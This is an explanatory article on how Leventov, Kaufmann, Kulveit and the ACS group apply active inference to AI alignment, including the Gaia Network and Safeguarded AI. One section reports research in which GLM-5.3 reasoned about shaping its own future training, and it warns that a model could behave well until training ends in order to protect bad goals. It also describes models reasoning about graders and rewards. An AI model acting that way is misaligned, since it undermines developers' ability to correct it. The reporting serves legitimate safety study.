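# Active inference in AI alignment research: the work of Leventov, Kaufmann, Kulveit and the ACS group

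## Active inference, and who applies it to alignment

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience, developed chiefly by Karl Friston in London. It holds that an agent perceives and acts through a single process, which reduces the mismatch between what its model of the world predicts and what it observes. Friston also proposed the free energy principle, a much broader claim that any system that persists, from a bacterium to a society, can be described as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. A few researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have taken up these ideas. Roman Leventov uses them to restate the alignment problem, and he and Rafael Kaufmann use them to design a shared network of world models. Jan Kulveit's group in Prague uses them to study both language models and agents made of other agents.

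### Prediction, error and action

Predictive processing, the older half of active inference, holds that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory inputs, down to how strongly each photoreceptor should fire. It does this with a generative model, a probability model of how hidden states of the world produce observations. Only the prediction error, the difference between prediction and input, travels back up and revises the model. For decades, cognitive scientists had instead pictured perception as running inwards, with the brain turning signals from the eye into more and more abstract representations. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Kulveit describes predictive processing, this part of active inference, as fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists.

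Active inference adds that the same machinery produces action, though neuroscientists disagree about this claim. In Kulveit's example, someone predicts that in a few seconds they will be holding a cup of tea. Their hand is empty, so the prediction is wrong. They can drop the belief, or they can make it true by reaching out and taking the cup. To produce the movement, the brain infers where the muscles are most likely to be now, given that the person will be holding the cup. Lower layers fill in the detail, down to individual muscle fibres.

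Filan objected that a photograph of one's own hand holding the cup would also remove the visual error, yet people don't pick up cups by looking at photographs. Kulveit replied that a static picture does not fit the brain's wider model of the world, though a better fake can. In the rubber hand experiments, an assistant touches a visible rubber hand in time with the subject's hidden real one, and people begin to react to the rubber hand as their own. Kulveit places the difference between perceiving and acting at the edge of the body. A photoreceptor can only signal what it detects, whereas a muscle contracted to 0.6 that receives the prediction 0.75 can remove the error by contracting further.

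### Variational free energy

To make "mismatch" exact, let x be the hidden state and o the observation. The generative model supplies the joint probability p(x,o). The ideal belief after observing o is the posterior p(x|o) = p(x,o)/p(o), but computing p(o) means summing over every possible hidden state, which is hopeless in a rich model. So the agent keeps an approximate belief q(x) and scores it by the variational free energy:

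F(q) = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x,o)]

E_q is an average weighted by q, and everything inside the brackets is something the agent has. Now replace p(x,o) with p(x|o)p(o):

F(q) = −ln p(o) + D_KL(q(x) ‖ p(x|o))

The surprise, −ln p(o), is larger when the observation is less probable under the model. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so F is an upper bound on surprise. Changing the belief q doesn't affect the surprise, so lowering F by changing q brings q closer to the true posterior.

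For example, an agent might give rain a prior probability of 0.3. The ground gets wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.2 if it does not, and the agent sees wet ground. This observation has probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so the surprise is −ln 0.41, about 0.89 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The correct posterior for rain is 0.27/0.41, about 0.66. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) gives a second way to split F, as the sum of inaccuracy and complexity. Inaccuracy is how badly the belief accounts for the observation, and complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior. The table uses this split to score three beliefs.

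| Belief in rain | Inaccuracy | Complexity | Free energy | Excess over surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (unchanged) | 1.16 | 0 | 1.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.66 (posterior) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.90 (overshoot) | 0.26 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 0.16 |

Moving from the prior to the posterior lowers free energy by about 0.27 nats. (The complexity in the middle row is a different quantity that also rounds to 0.27.) A belief of 0.9 explains the wet ground better still, but it is further from the prior than the evidence warrants, so free energy goes back up.

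Only a different observation, not a change in belief, could lower the remaining 0.89. Dry ground has a probability of 0.59 under this model, and so a surprise of 0.53. Action matters here because it gives an agent some influence over what it observes.

### Plans and preferences

An agent choosing a plan has no future observations to work with, so it averages over the ones it predicts. The score for a plan π is the expected free energy, which the agent tries to make small:

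G(π) ≈ −E_Q[ln p̃(o)] − E_Q[D_KL(Q(x|o) ‖ Q(x|π))]

Q stands for the agent's predictions under the plan. The term with p̃ is small when the plan leads to outcomes the agent wants. The divergence measures how much the observations would shift the agent's beliefs, and the minus sign makes this learning count in a plan's favour. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, test their agents on a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue that reveals which arm. Visiting the cue gives no reward, but if the arms start out equally likely, a reliable cue provides ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information, so a plan that visits the cue first can beat one that guesses.

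The distribution p̃ is the preference prior. It encodes what the agent wants as though it were what the agent expects. Kulveit gives the example of body temperature. Evolution has fixed the brain's expectation of it, so a cold person cannot update that expectation and be fine with being cold. Researchers call this a "fixed prior", a term Kulveit thinks is unfortunate. People learn other beliefs around these fixed priors that also work as goals, such as the belief that they will be wearing a jacket when it is ten degrees outside.

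The designer of an engineered system can specify the distribution explicitly. In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) suggest making p̃ proportional to e^(−βL), where L is a loss and β sets how strongly the agent cares about it. If a stakeholder considers one outcome a hundred times as desirable as another with one more unit of loss, β is ln 100, about 4.6.

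Kulveit told Filan that an agent without a preference prior would explore a bit and otherwise try to make its environment more predictable. The formula supports this. If p̃ is just the agent's own forecast of what it will see, the two terms reduce to one, the average uncertainty about observations given the state of the world. The agent then tends to move towards places where what it sees follows reliably from what is there. Anything else an active inference agent values, such as food, company or human welfare, has to enter through the preference prior, and the theory doesn't specify what that prior should contain.

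### Does it say more than reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train agents, adjusts an agent to maximise a sum of rewards. Defenders of active inference object that exploration has to be added to reinforcement learning separately. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) makes an engineering case for active inference, arguing that it brings perception, control, learning and curiosity under a single objective. Critics doubt that the single objective brings any benefit.

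The best-known criticism within alignment comes from Steven Byrnes, a researcher with a background in physics who studies the brain's algorithms. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that the cortex has a generative model and learns from prediction errors, but he criticizes the principle as a grand theory of the whole brain. He argues, and proponents agree, that it is a tautology, meaning that it follows mathematically from its assumptions and no experiment could refute it. That alone is not a flaw, since Noether's theorem in physics (every symmetry brings a conservation law) is a tautology in the same sense. But physicists keep running into Noether's theorem when they try to prove other things, whereas Byrnes has found every claim he has met about the brain's algorithms easier to discuss without free energy.

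Byrnes's test case is a thermostat. One can say that it "predicts" a constant temperature and that the heater makes the prediction come true. He then asks what happens when two thermostats are wired to one heater through an AND gate. Anyone who thinks of a thermostat as a feedback controller can answer at once, and Byrnes bets that even experts in active inference would answer that way. He also denies that perceiving and acting could be one algorithm. After a failed prediction, the brain can observe what it should have predicted, but after a failed action it can't observe what it should have done, so it needs a different way to learn actions.

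Leventov (2023) replied within days in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, defending the framework for its generality. Nobody knows what architecture the first human-level AI will have, he argues, so alignment needs a vocabulary that does not depend on one. He thinks control theory suits systems that engineers design but gives a very incomplete picture of brains and neural networks, which are grown or trained. He also says that active inference yields a standard form of reinforcement learning as a limiting case, but the reverse is not true. Leventov grants that a brain may well run separate algorithms for perceiving and acting, but argues that they are coupled and that the coupled system deserves study too.

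This is a fair defence of having a general vocabulary, but it is a weaker answer to the thermostat example. Byrnes complains that the vocabulary makes easy questions harder, so a reply needs to show that it makes a hard question easier. Leventov offers one candidate, the 2022 DishBrain experiment, in which neurons grown in a dish improved at the video game Pong within five minutes when they received feedback designed according to the theory. He thinks the result is hard to make sense of without the theory, though he grants that it should be possible.

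In December 2024 Byrnes added an objection to the preference prior: people can want things they do not expect, and expect things they do not want. The mathematics allows for this, since p̃ and Q are separate distributions and can differ by any amount. But "prediction" then has two meanings, which is close to Byrnes's complaint. Kulveit thinks people really do blur wanting and expecting. If one mechanism handles both, humans should be prone to wishful thinking, and he suspects that this explains a good share of the known cognitive biases.

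A more technical doubt concerns expected free energy itself. Proponents present it as what free energy minimisation becomes when an agent looks ahead, with curiosity as a by-product. Millidge and colleagues extended the ordinary free energy into the future as literally as they could and obtained a different quantity, which penalises information gain. An agent that minimised it would pursue its goals while learning as little as possible. Subtracting the expected information gain from this quantity gives the usual formula, so they conclude that curiosity is built into the formula by construction. They do not object to using the formula, but they dispute the claim that the free energy principle requires it.

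The question is still open. Nuijten and colleagues recover expected free energy from an ordinary variational free energy by adding "epistemic priors" to the model, but these priors are chosen to reward informative plans, so curiosity is still added by hand, now through the priors. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) finds that an obvious way of turning expected free energy into a proper variational free energy makes two of its terms cancel exactly.

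In *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), Beren Millidge, who did his doctorate on these problems, calls active inference and reinforcement learning "extremely similar". Both turn decisions into Bayesian inference, and they differ mainly in how reward enters the model. When he rebuilt active inference agents with deep neural networks, they performed about as well as deep reinforcement learning, with "no particular secret sauce". *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) likewise reports that such agents often match classical algorithms on standard benchmarks, and that the computation needed to evaluate expected free energy over many steps has held them back. Millidge also finds the neuroscientific evidence weak. He does see some use for alignment, because many feared failures involve an AI that is too sure of its goals, and Bayesian methods represent uncertainty well.

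Kulveit builds on active inference but is cautious about it. He told Filan that trying to explain everything with the free energy principle may be too ambitious, and that the mathematics is unfinished, rather like quantum mechanics in the 1920s. He prefers active inference to reinforcement learning partly for aesthetic reasons and partly because a language model's initial training involves no reward, which makes it awkward to describe in terms of reinforcement learning. He is drawn to the theory because he hopes for something like a physics of intelligent systems, which he thinks would serve alignment better than a collection of heuristics.

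### From single agents to ecosystems

Leventov also draws on *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a 2022 white paper from the company VERSES. In it, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues argue that advanced AI should be a network of many agents, including people, that share parts of their generative models. In their example, six people in a dark room who call out what they touch identify an elephant sooner than one person would alone, but they need common notions of "trunk" and "leg". The paper therefore proposes a common modelling language and protocol for agents to share beliefs and the uncertainty attached to them. It discusses alignment briefly, as agents' ability to share parts of their models and take one another's perspective, and acknowledges that addressing bias and abuse of power will also require law and social policy. Its roadmap gave six months for curious,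 belief-based agents, one year for a stage it equates with artificial general intelligence, two years for agents that model their users' minds, and eight years for shared superintelligence. All but the last of those dates have passed, and the large gains since then have come from deep learning, which the paper places at stage zero. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, who doubted the origins of expected free energy, also co-wrote the paper.

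### The people and the group

Leventov publishes mostly on LessWrong, a forum for much informal alignment research, and co-wrote *Predictive Minds* (2023), a paper on language models, with Kulveit. He supports active inference but also criticizes it. In his reply to Byrnes, he treats it as inspired by the free energy principle rather than derived from it. He compares it to Newtonian mechanics and calls it "doomed" as a final theory of agency, because most minds cannot fit all their beliefs into one coherent probability model.

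Kaufmann works at Primordia, a company in Cascais, Portugal. He came to active inference by studying groups. In 2021 he, Pranav Gupta and Jacob Taylor published an active inference model of collective intelligence, which Friston and colleagues cite. He and Leventov designed the Gaia Network.

Kulveit was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked on AI alignment and existential risk. After leaving, he co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), which he leads.

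ACS is a small group at Charles University in Prague. It expects many humans, AIs and institutions to all hold some power, and studies what alignment means in that situation, whereas much alignment research assumes one human and one AI. Its most ambitious project is to develop a mathematics of hierarchical agency, meaning agents composed of other agents. Kulveit told Filan that he considers the mathematics around active inference a more promising starting point for this than the alternatives.

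## Leventov's essays and the joint paper on language models

In essays on LessWrong, Leventov treats agreement on goals as one of several layers of alignment. He argues that agreement on how to reason, how the world works and what is currently true matters more. He thinks it is a mistake to start by trying to get an active inference agent's preference prior right, the distribution that encodes its goals.

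### Goals inside a world model

Leventov makes the case most directly in *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, which began as a comment on a post by the alignment researcher Nate Soares. The argument has five steps:

1. An active inference agent compares plans. A plan is a sequence of actions together with the states of the world that the agent predicts along the way. The agent takes the first step of the plan with the lowest expected free energy, then reconsiders.
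2. What people call the agent's goals are predicted states within a plan. They are tentative, and the agent can drop them at any step.
3. These predictions come from the agent's generative model. The model contains a methodology (logic, standards of evidence, ethical deliberation), a science (how the world changes) and a set of facts (the state it is in now), though the three overlap.
4. Agents who share a methodology can work out their disagreements about science, and the two together help them agree on facts.
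5. Agents who agree on all three should reach the same predictions and plans, so goal alignment will "take care of itself". If they disagree on methodology and science, any agreement on goals will break down sooner or later.

Soares's post used happiness as an example of a goal. Leventov points out that "make people happy" leaves open what happiness is, how to measure it, whether other animals count, and whether merging people with machines is an acceptable way to achieve it. In *Refinement of Active Inference agency ontology*, from December 2023, he makes a similar point about founding a colony on Mars. Someone with scientific, economic and psychological models can estimate the colony's cost and chance of success, but without a model of the world there is nothing to quantify.

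A shared goal can leave a lot undecided. Suppose a person and an AI manage a lake, and both want its fish stock to recover. The person is 80% sure that overfishing caused the decline, while the AI is 80% sure that pollution did. They can afford either to close the fishery or to clean the inflow, but not both. Closing the fishery works with probability 0.8 if the cause is overfishing and 0.3 if it is pollution. Cleaning the inflow works with probability 0.2 if the cause is overfishing and 0.9 if it is pollution. Then a survey finds that the stock has also fallen in a part of the lake where nobody fishes. Both managers think this finding has a probability of 0.1 if the cause is overfishing and 0.8 if it is pollution.

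| Manager | Belief in overfishing | Chance of recovery if they close the fishery | Chance of recovery if they clean the inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, before the survey | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| AI, before the survey | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Person, after the survey | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| AI, after the survey | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.88 |

They start out wanting opposite plans and end up wanting the same one without having to discuss goals. They agree only because they interpret the survey in the same way, which is why Leventov puts methodology first. If the person had thought the finding equally likely under either cause, they would still want to close the fishery.

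*AI alignment as a translation problem*, his February 2024 essay, describes the general procedure. Two agents have measured different things about a system and have different interests in it. They exchange information, and each tries to extend its model until both can describe the system in terms they accept. Then they look for a plan that each considers beneficial, carry it out, observe the results and talk again. Leventov expects AIs to perceive far more about most systems than people do, so most of the translation would consist of people learning from AIs. He therefore wants developers to build AIs that generalise the way humans do, which would leave less to translate. *Alignment as Translation*, an earlier essay by another author, puts the problem in similar terms. According to a summary of that essay, its proposals only reduce the amount of translation, and none explains how to make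 the first translation.

### Same beliefs, different wants

An AI could share all our beliefs and still have different preferences. Suppose the AI at the lake works for the factory that pollutes the inflow. It agrees that cleaning is more likely to bring back the fish, but it recommends closing the fishery because cleaning would cost the factory money. The formula for expected free energy allows for this case, in which the two managers have the same forecast Q but different preference priors p̃.

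Leventov can answer this, since he counts ethics as part of methodology. In *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, which he wrote soon after ChatGPT appeared, he describes goals as beliefs about one's own preferences. On that view, the factory's AI does not share the person's whole model after all. But this saves the argument by definition, because it only moves goal alignment into methodology, where it is as hard as before. For the argument to rest on more than a definition, Leventov would need to show that ethics works like a science, so that agents who reason well come to want the same things. The essay on goal alignment assumes this without arguing for it. In *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, he himself writes that the theory in its most general form leaves open where preferences come from.

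Identical values might not be enough either. One commenter imagined cloning an agent and putting both copies in an environment that can support only one, so that they have to compete even though they agree about everything. Leventov called this a valid caveat and said his post should have taken more account of game theory. The translation essay avoids the problem by assuming that each agent must respect the other's interests, and it sets aside deception and bargaining power.

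The argument shows that sharing a stated goal isn't enough, because an AI can sincerely follow an instruction and still do something its users would hate. But it gives no reason to think that sharing a model is enough. Aligning beliefs without preferences is just as "futile" as aligning preferences without beliefs.

### A portfolio of theories

Leventov doesn't expect active inference, or any other single theory, to capture everything people value. In *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories*, he argues that a model simple enough to compute with will always miss some human values, while one detailed enough to capture them all, such as a whole-brain emulation, might be able to suffer. So he wants developers to apply several theories to the same AI. In his example, which uses figures he calls fictitious, one theory captures 90% of the complexity of human values, a second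 brings the total to 95%, and a third to 97%. He would concentrate the field's effort on at most five to seven existing theories. To qualify, a theory should be scientifically sound, have the backing of a major lab or an influential researcher, and be suited to use in software.

A portfolio gains more when the theories' blind spots overlap less. If two theories each capture 90% and their omissions are independent, together they capture 99%. If they miss the same things, the second adds nothing. Leventov thinks it very unlikely that all existing theories share a blind spot, but he offers no evidence. There is some reason to doubt his claim, since several of the usual candidates infer people's values from their behaviour by assuming that people act more or less rationally.

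He applies the same attitude to active inference. In the *Refinement* essay he says that no framework for agency is "foundational", and that researchers should judge each one by how well it helps with practical problems such as control, interpretability and cooperation. He also suspects that active inference is too constrained to model negotiations between people, companies or countries, because of the problem with incoherent beliefs that he raised in his reply to Byrnes.

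Leventov's public writing has since turned towards institutions. In later forum comments, he says value alignment is over-emphasised and prefers "context alignment", a continual process in which agents adjust to one another, as people do through empathy and rapport. He thinks some misalignment should remain because it is a source of diversity, but that laws and norms should limit it.

The newest essay on Leventov's LessWrong page, "Personal agents", dates from June 2025 and does not use active inference. He urges people to run their own open-source AI agents instead of relying on big vendors' agents. He argues that new AI-enabled institutions will remain prototypes unless many people have agents that can represent them in social and political life, and that vendors have little commercial reason to provide such agents. Two weeks earlier, Kulveit had taken a more sceptical view in an essay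 carried by the podcast *LessWrong (30+ Karma)* (2025). He pointed out that corporations and states pursue goals too, so anyone who expects personal AIs to level the playing field has to say whether corporations and states also get AI representatives, and if not, why not.

### Language models as agents with a missing link

*Predictive Minds*, which Leventov wrote with Kulveit and Clem von Stengel of ACS, applies active inference to existing AI systems. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. The paper argues that such models already fit active inference, except that the path from a model's actions back to its perceptions is weak. Many researchers in 2023 instead regarded the models as passive. Some called them "stochastic parrots", and others saw them as simulators that imitate whatever process produced the text.

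Tokens correspond to sensations, and training corresponds to perception because it adjusts the model to reduce prediction errors. The paper compares these odd sensations to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. To a brain that knew nothing else, fantasy worlds would seem as real as current affairs. The paper therefore treats some of a language model's hallucinations, or confident false statements, as normal for a system in this position.

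Each token the model outputs serves as a tiny action. A user may carry out a plan that the model suggests or publish its text on a website, and another program may take its output as input. People also pick up ideas from it. Some of the resulting changes in the world eventually appear in the text on which developers train later models.

That return path was slow in 2023. Developers trained a new generation about once a year, and little of what a model had done in use reached the next one. The paper also requires successive models to be similar enough for the later one to identify with the earlier one. It foresaw three ways in which the loop might tighten, starting with the loosest:

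- A model's published outputs end up in the training text of its successor.
- Developers use conversations with users to fine-tune later versions of the same model.
- The model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' responses to them.

Filan objected that the loop is already closed, because each token a language model produces joins the context it reads before producing the next. Kulveit agreed that this closes the loop while the model is running, but compared it to a short-term memory that is never stored. The model's deep picture of the world comes from its initial training, in which it never acts. He suspects that a system that first learns by watching will find it hard to get causality right later. For example, if a model invents an expert, the invention joins its context, and the model can't distinguish it from something it was told. People with delusions of control similarly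 attribute their own movements to an outside force.

Part of this reply doesn't depend on active inference. Robert Kirk, in an exchange with Leventov, argued that training on a fixed dataset may leave even very large models confused about causes, because they never intervene. In one of his examples, people who eat ice cream are more likely to be wearing shorts, but handing someone an ice cream won't make them change clothes, and a model that only observes has no sure way to learn this.

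### What should happen when the loop closes

*Predictive Minds* makes two predictions about a tighter loop. The first is that models will become more agentic, meaning they will learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tries to make them do so. For this reason, Kulveit told Filan that it is risky to base safety arguments on the idea that language models only simulate, a state he considers unstable.

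The paper doesn't make clear how a model would develop a drive to shape future text. Ordinary training adjusts a model to fit text that already exists. If the model's earlier outputs made that text more predictable, training doesn't credit those outputs for it. Reinforcement learning does give outputs such credit, through its rewards.

Kulveit and Filan also discuss what the model would steer towards. They agree that initial training gives a language model nothing like the fixed priors that make a cold person seek warmth. Kulveit thinks later training partly supplies such priors by fixing the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubts that these beliefs could be deeply ingrained, since people can undo a large model's safety training for under a hundred dollars. Kulveit accepts that the mechanism is different in humans, whose fixed priors are present from the start.

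The second prediction is that models will become more self-aware. Someone who saw the world only through security cameras around a large building could learn its layout and still not know which of the people on screen they were. The quickest way to find out would be to wave a hand. Filan suggested that they could instead look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agreed that such clues help, as would knowing that you're wearing a blue coat, but thinks they are slower and less reliable than acting. He added that language models already get such clues from text about language models. This would explain why many models from other companies have called themselves ChatGPT, the system that such text discussed most.

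### Evidence from models trained as agents

Developers have since closed the loop in a way the paper mentions only briefly. They put a model in a simulated workplace, let it attempt long tasks, and adjust it according to the results. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes reinforcement learning in which the model learns continuously from long interactions. According to Constellation Research, Z.ai attributes every improvement in a later version, GLM-5.3, to further training of this general kind. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that one of the methods updates the model on single attempts, without waiting for a whole batch to finish. Such updates come far faster than yearly retraining, but the model acts in practice environments rather than among its users.

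GLM-5.3 also provides striking evidence on self-awareness. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally considered how its actions might affect later versions of itself. For example, it reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and so become more likely in future. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reviewing routine tests at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for signs of scheming. Nobody had prompted the model to reason this way, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models. In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way, by behaving well until training is over.

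This counts against one of Leventov's earlier forecasts. In the *Properties* essay, he was "very sceptical" that chat models would connect themselves with their own training process. He argued that a pure language model could not tell training from use because its training text includes conversations with earlier versions. GLM-5.3 plainly can make the connection. It is less clear whether models can correctly tell when they are in training. Researchers at OpenAI found that by the end of one phase of reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about tests and rewards was so elaborate in some scenarios that they struggled to say whether it believed it was in training. A model could also correctly recognise a safety test but misjudge which behaviour would earn reward.

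Tests reported by the researcher David Africa in March 2026 also bear on the claim that models can't tell their own outputs from their inputs. They examined whether models notice that someone has altered "their" side of a conversation. The ability was shallow, varied between models and rarely appeared unprompted, but recent Claude models detected the changes rather well when asked. So the confusion Kulveit described persists, though it doesn't look permanent.

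All this fits the prediction that models which act will become more aware of themselves, but ordinary reinforcement learning explains it at least as well and accounts for the details better. If graders decide what a model learns, working out what they want earns it more reward, and a model that does so will end up thinking about tests, rewards and training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of this sort of reward-seeking. Active inference gives no particular reason to expect a model to dwell on its graders. Another possible source is the text that models read, which now contains a lot about how companies train and test AI, much like Filan's desk of monitors.

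Researchers would have to remove the reward to tell these explanations apart. They could continue training two copies of a language model on next-token prediction alone, giving one copy records of its own interactions and the other records of a different model's. If *Predictive Minds* is right, the first copy should become better at recognising itself and, over repeated rounds, begin to steer what it later reads. An account based on reward gives no reason to expect the steering. Researchers can't use GLM-5.3 to decide between the explanations because its training included reward.

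A 2025 comment by Leventov is also in tension with the paper. Leventov wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of that year, could already achieve very reliable agency over long tasks, and that engineers only needed to give it better surrounding software and more computation at run time. If so, much of what people want from an agent comes from the loop that Filan pointed to, without any change to the model's weights.

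*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes an architecture that places a language model inside an active inference agent. The agent would hold its beliefs in ordinary language so that people could inspect them. The paper reports no experiments.

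## The Gaia Network and its tests

Leventov argues that people and AIs need to agree about how the world works before they can agree on plans. *Gaia Network* (Kaufmann and Leventov, December 2023) proposes infrastructure for reaching that agreement. It would resemble the Web, with probabilistic models of parts of the world in place of pages. Kaufmann and Leventov had worked on the design since 2018, but they presented it as a practical route to the goals of the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), a plan by the software engineer David Dalrymple (davidad).

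### The plan behind it

In OAA, AI systems would help scientists write a formal model of the world that people could understand. People would state, in the model's terms, which outcomes must not happen. Other AI systems would then search for a plan, and people would carry it out only after a checking program had proved that it kept the probability of those outcomes low. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad explains that the world model would contain a set of probability distributions, because nobody knows which one is right. This approach is called infra-Bayesian. If the distributions put the chance of a disaster anywhere between 0.1% and 3%, the checker would use 3%.

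The plan makes three large assumptions: that science can supply an adequate model, that people can find a list of features whose absence makes catastrophe unlikely, and that algorithms can check plans of this size. davidad considered all three plausible and expected any failure to show up before deployment.

### A Gaia agent for one plot of land

A Gaia agent holds a probabilistic model of one specified part of the world, its target, which may be a single field or something as general as "all farms". For example, the target might be a plot whose owner wants to sell credits for carbon stored in the soil. The agent's context is a machine-readable description that identifies the plot, lists the available satellite feeds and field reports, and links each to a quantity in the model. It also includes anything the agent controls, such as an irrigation valve.

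The model relates soil carbon to rainfall, soil type and what the owner plants. The agent starts from prior estimates, updates them on the data, forecasts how the soil will fare under different plans and recommends one. It then shares its updated estimates, but not the raw data, with agents that model the same quantities.

Those agents pool the estimates with their own. In a simplified example, one farm estimates that cover crops add 2.0 ± 0.5 tonnes of carbon per hectare each year, and another estimates 3.0 ± 1.0. If both are measuring the same thing and their errors are independent, each estimate gets a weight of one over its squared error, which is 4 for the first farm and 1 for the second. The pooled estimate is (4 × 2.0 + 1 × 3.0)/5 = 2.2, with an error of about 0.45. In the actual design, each farm keeps its own estimate and only moves it towards the pooled one, because farms differ.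 Each agent also decides how much to trust the others, so two agents can hold different pooled estimates of the same quantity.

The network uses free energy reduction as its unit of account. An agent that uses someone else's estimate calculates how much the estimate lowers its own variational free energy and credits the source with that amount. Suppose a third farm has only a vague guess of 3 ± 3 and then measures 2.5 on its own land, with a measurement error of 1. If it does exact inference, its free energy equals its surprise, which is 2.08 nats under the vague guess and 1.05 under the pooled estimate, so it credits the first two farms with about one nat. If it had measured 6, the pooled estimate would have raised its free energy by about 4.5 nats, and this increase would count against the first two farms.

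Kaufmann and Leventov want these credits to grow into an economy in which agents pay for useful knowledge. But a nat measures an improvement in one agent's own model, and most people value a nat of certainty about a garden less than one about a pandemic. The network would need exchange rates between nats from different models, which Kaufmann and Leventov left to later work.

### Small loops and less proof

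OAA clearly separates building the world model from acting on it. A Gaia agent does both for its own part of the world, then observes what happened and updates its model. Kaufmann and Leventov expect many small loops to be harder to fool than one loop for the whole of civilisation, because each agent keeps testing its model against what happens. They also think small loops suit existing institutions. Financial regulators already tell banks to change how they model risk, and could do the same with Gaia agents. They complain that OAA leaves unclear who would train and deploy the systems that carry out the plan, or what legal status those systems would have.

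The network also requires much less formality. An agent can join with any model that supports approximate Bayesian inference, and Kaufmann and Leventov would consider relaxing even that requirement. They would add infra-Bayesian models once the tools exist. Until then, they argue, a network of ordinary models would be far better than today's risk analysis, which is scattered across agencies and companies that barely exchange information.

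The Gaia Network gives up the guarantee that OAA was supposed to provide. A crop model can be corrected after each year's harvest, but a model of a catastrophe that happens only once can't be corrected this way, and that is the case for which davidad wanted proof.

### What became of OAA

In 2024 davidad, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others generalised the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber discuss them in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. By 2024 davidad was running Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate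 only behind "gatekeepers" that check its actions.

Rapid AI progress led the programme to change that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had stopped the programme's machine-learning strand because he now expected many of the capabilities it was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for that strand into open-source tools that AI agents can use to write software and prove it correct. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027.

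Ammann now directs the programme and davidad advises it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* report that davidad no longer holds OAA's assumption that the world will coordinate to make everyone use AI safely. He now hopes that well-aligned AIs will use formal proofs to establish trust with each other and will cooperate against rogue ones.

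These changes support Kaufmann and Leventov's suspicion that OAA was too ambitious to build all at once. But ARIA responded by starting with a narrower set of problems and keeping the proofs, whereas the Gaia Network retains OAA's broad scope without the proofs.

### Would it converge on the truth?

Kaufmann and Leventov offer what they call a heuristic argument that the network would become more accurate and resist bad data. Each agent takes the network's current estimates as its prior, updates them on its own observations and shares the result. Observations should therefore eventually contradict any error that matters in practice. To account for mistaken or fraudulent contributions, agents use trust models, which might rate a dataset by its publisher and the accuracy of that publisher's earlier data. The network never deletes anything, so an agent that discovers a bad source can recompute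 its estimates without it. As accuracy improves, filtering takes less effort and taking part becomes more valuable, which attracts more contributors.

This argument depends mostly on the trust models. Suppose ten fake farms join the two in the pooling example, and each fake reports 6.0 ± 0.5. If agents weight reports only by their stated errors, the pooled estimate rises from 2.2 to about 5.6. If a trust model cuts each fake's weight to a hundredth of its original value, the estimate is about 2.5. The honest reports are in the record either way, but agents have to identify them. Trust models are also models on the network, so they have to learn from the same mixture of good and bad reports. Kaufmann and Leventov had not fully built or validated them.

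Kaufmann and Leventov compare the network to open-source software, which also improves through many unvetted contributions. But a claim about soil carbon is harder to check than a program, which anyone can run to see whether it works, because someone has to take soil samples in the field.

Honest agents can converge on a falsehood too. If a model gives a hypothesis a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. Kaufmann and Leventov acknowledge this in a footnote and add that it happens routinely, whenever a modeller picks too simple a structure. Suppose a hundred farms each estimate soil carbon to within 0.5 tonnes, and all rely on a satellite product that reads one tonne too high. If none of their models allows for a biased satellite, pooling shrinks the stated error to 0.05 tonnes but leaves the estimate one tonne too high. Adding more farms would shrink the stated error further without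 reducing the bias. Kaufmann and Leventov propose a layer of higher-level models to compare model structures, but this helps only if one of the structures includes the biased satellite.

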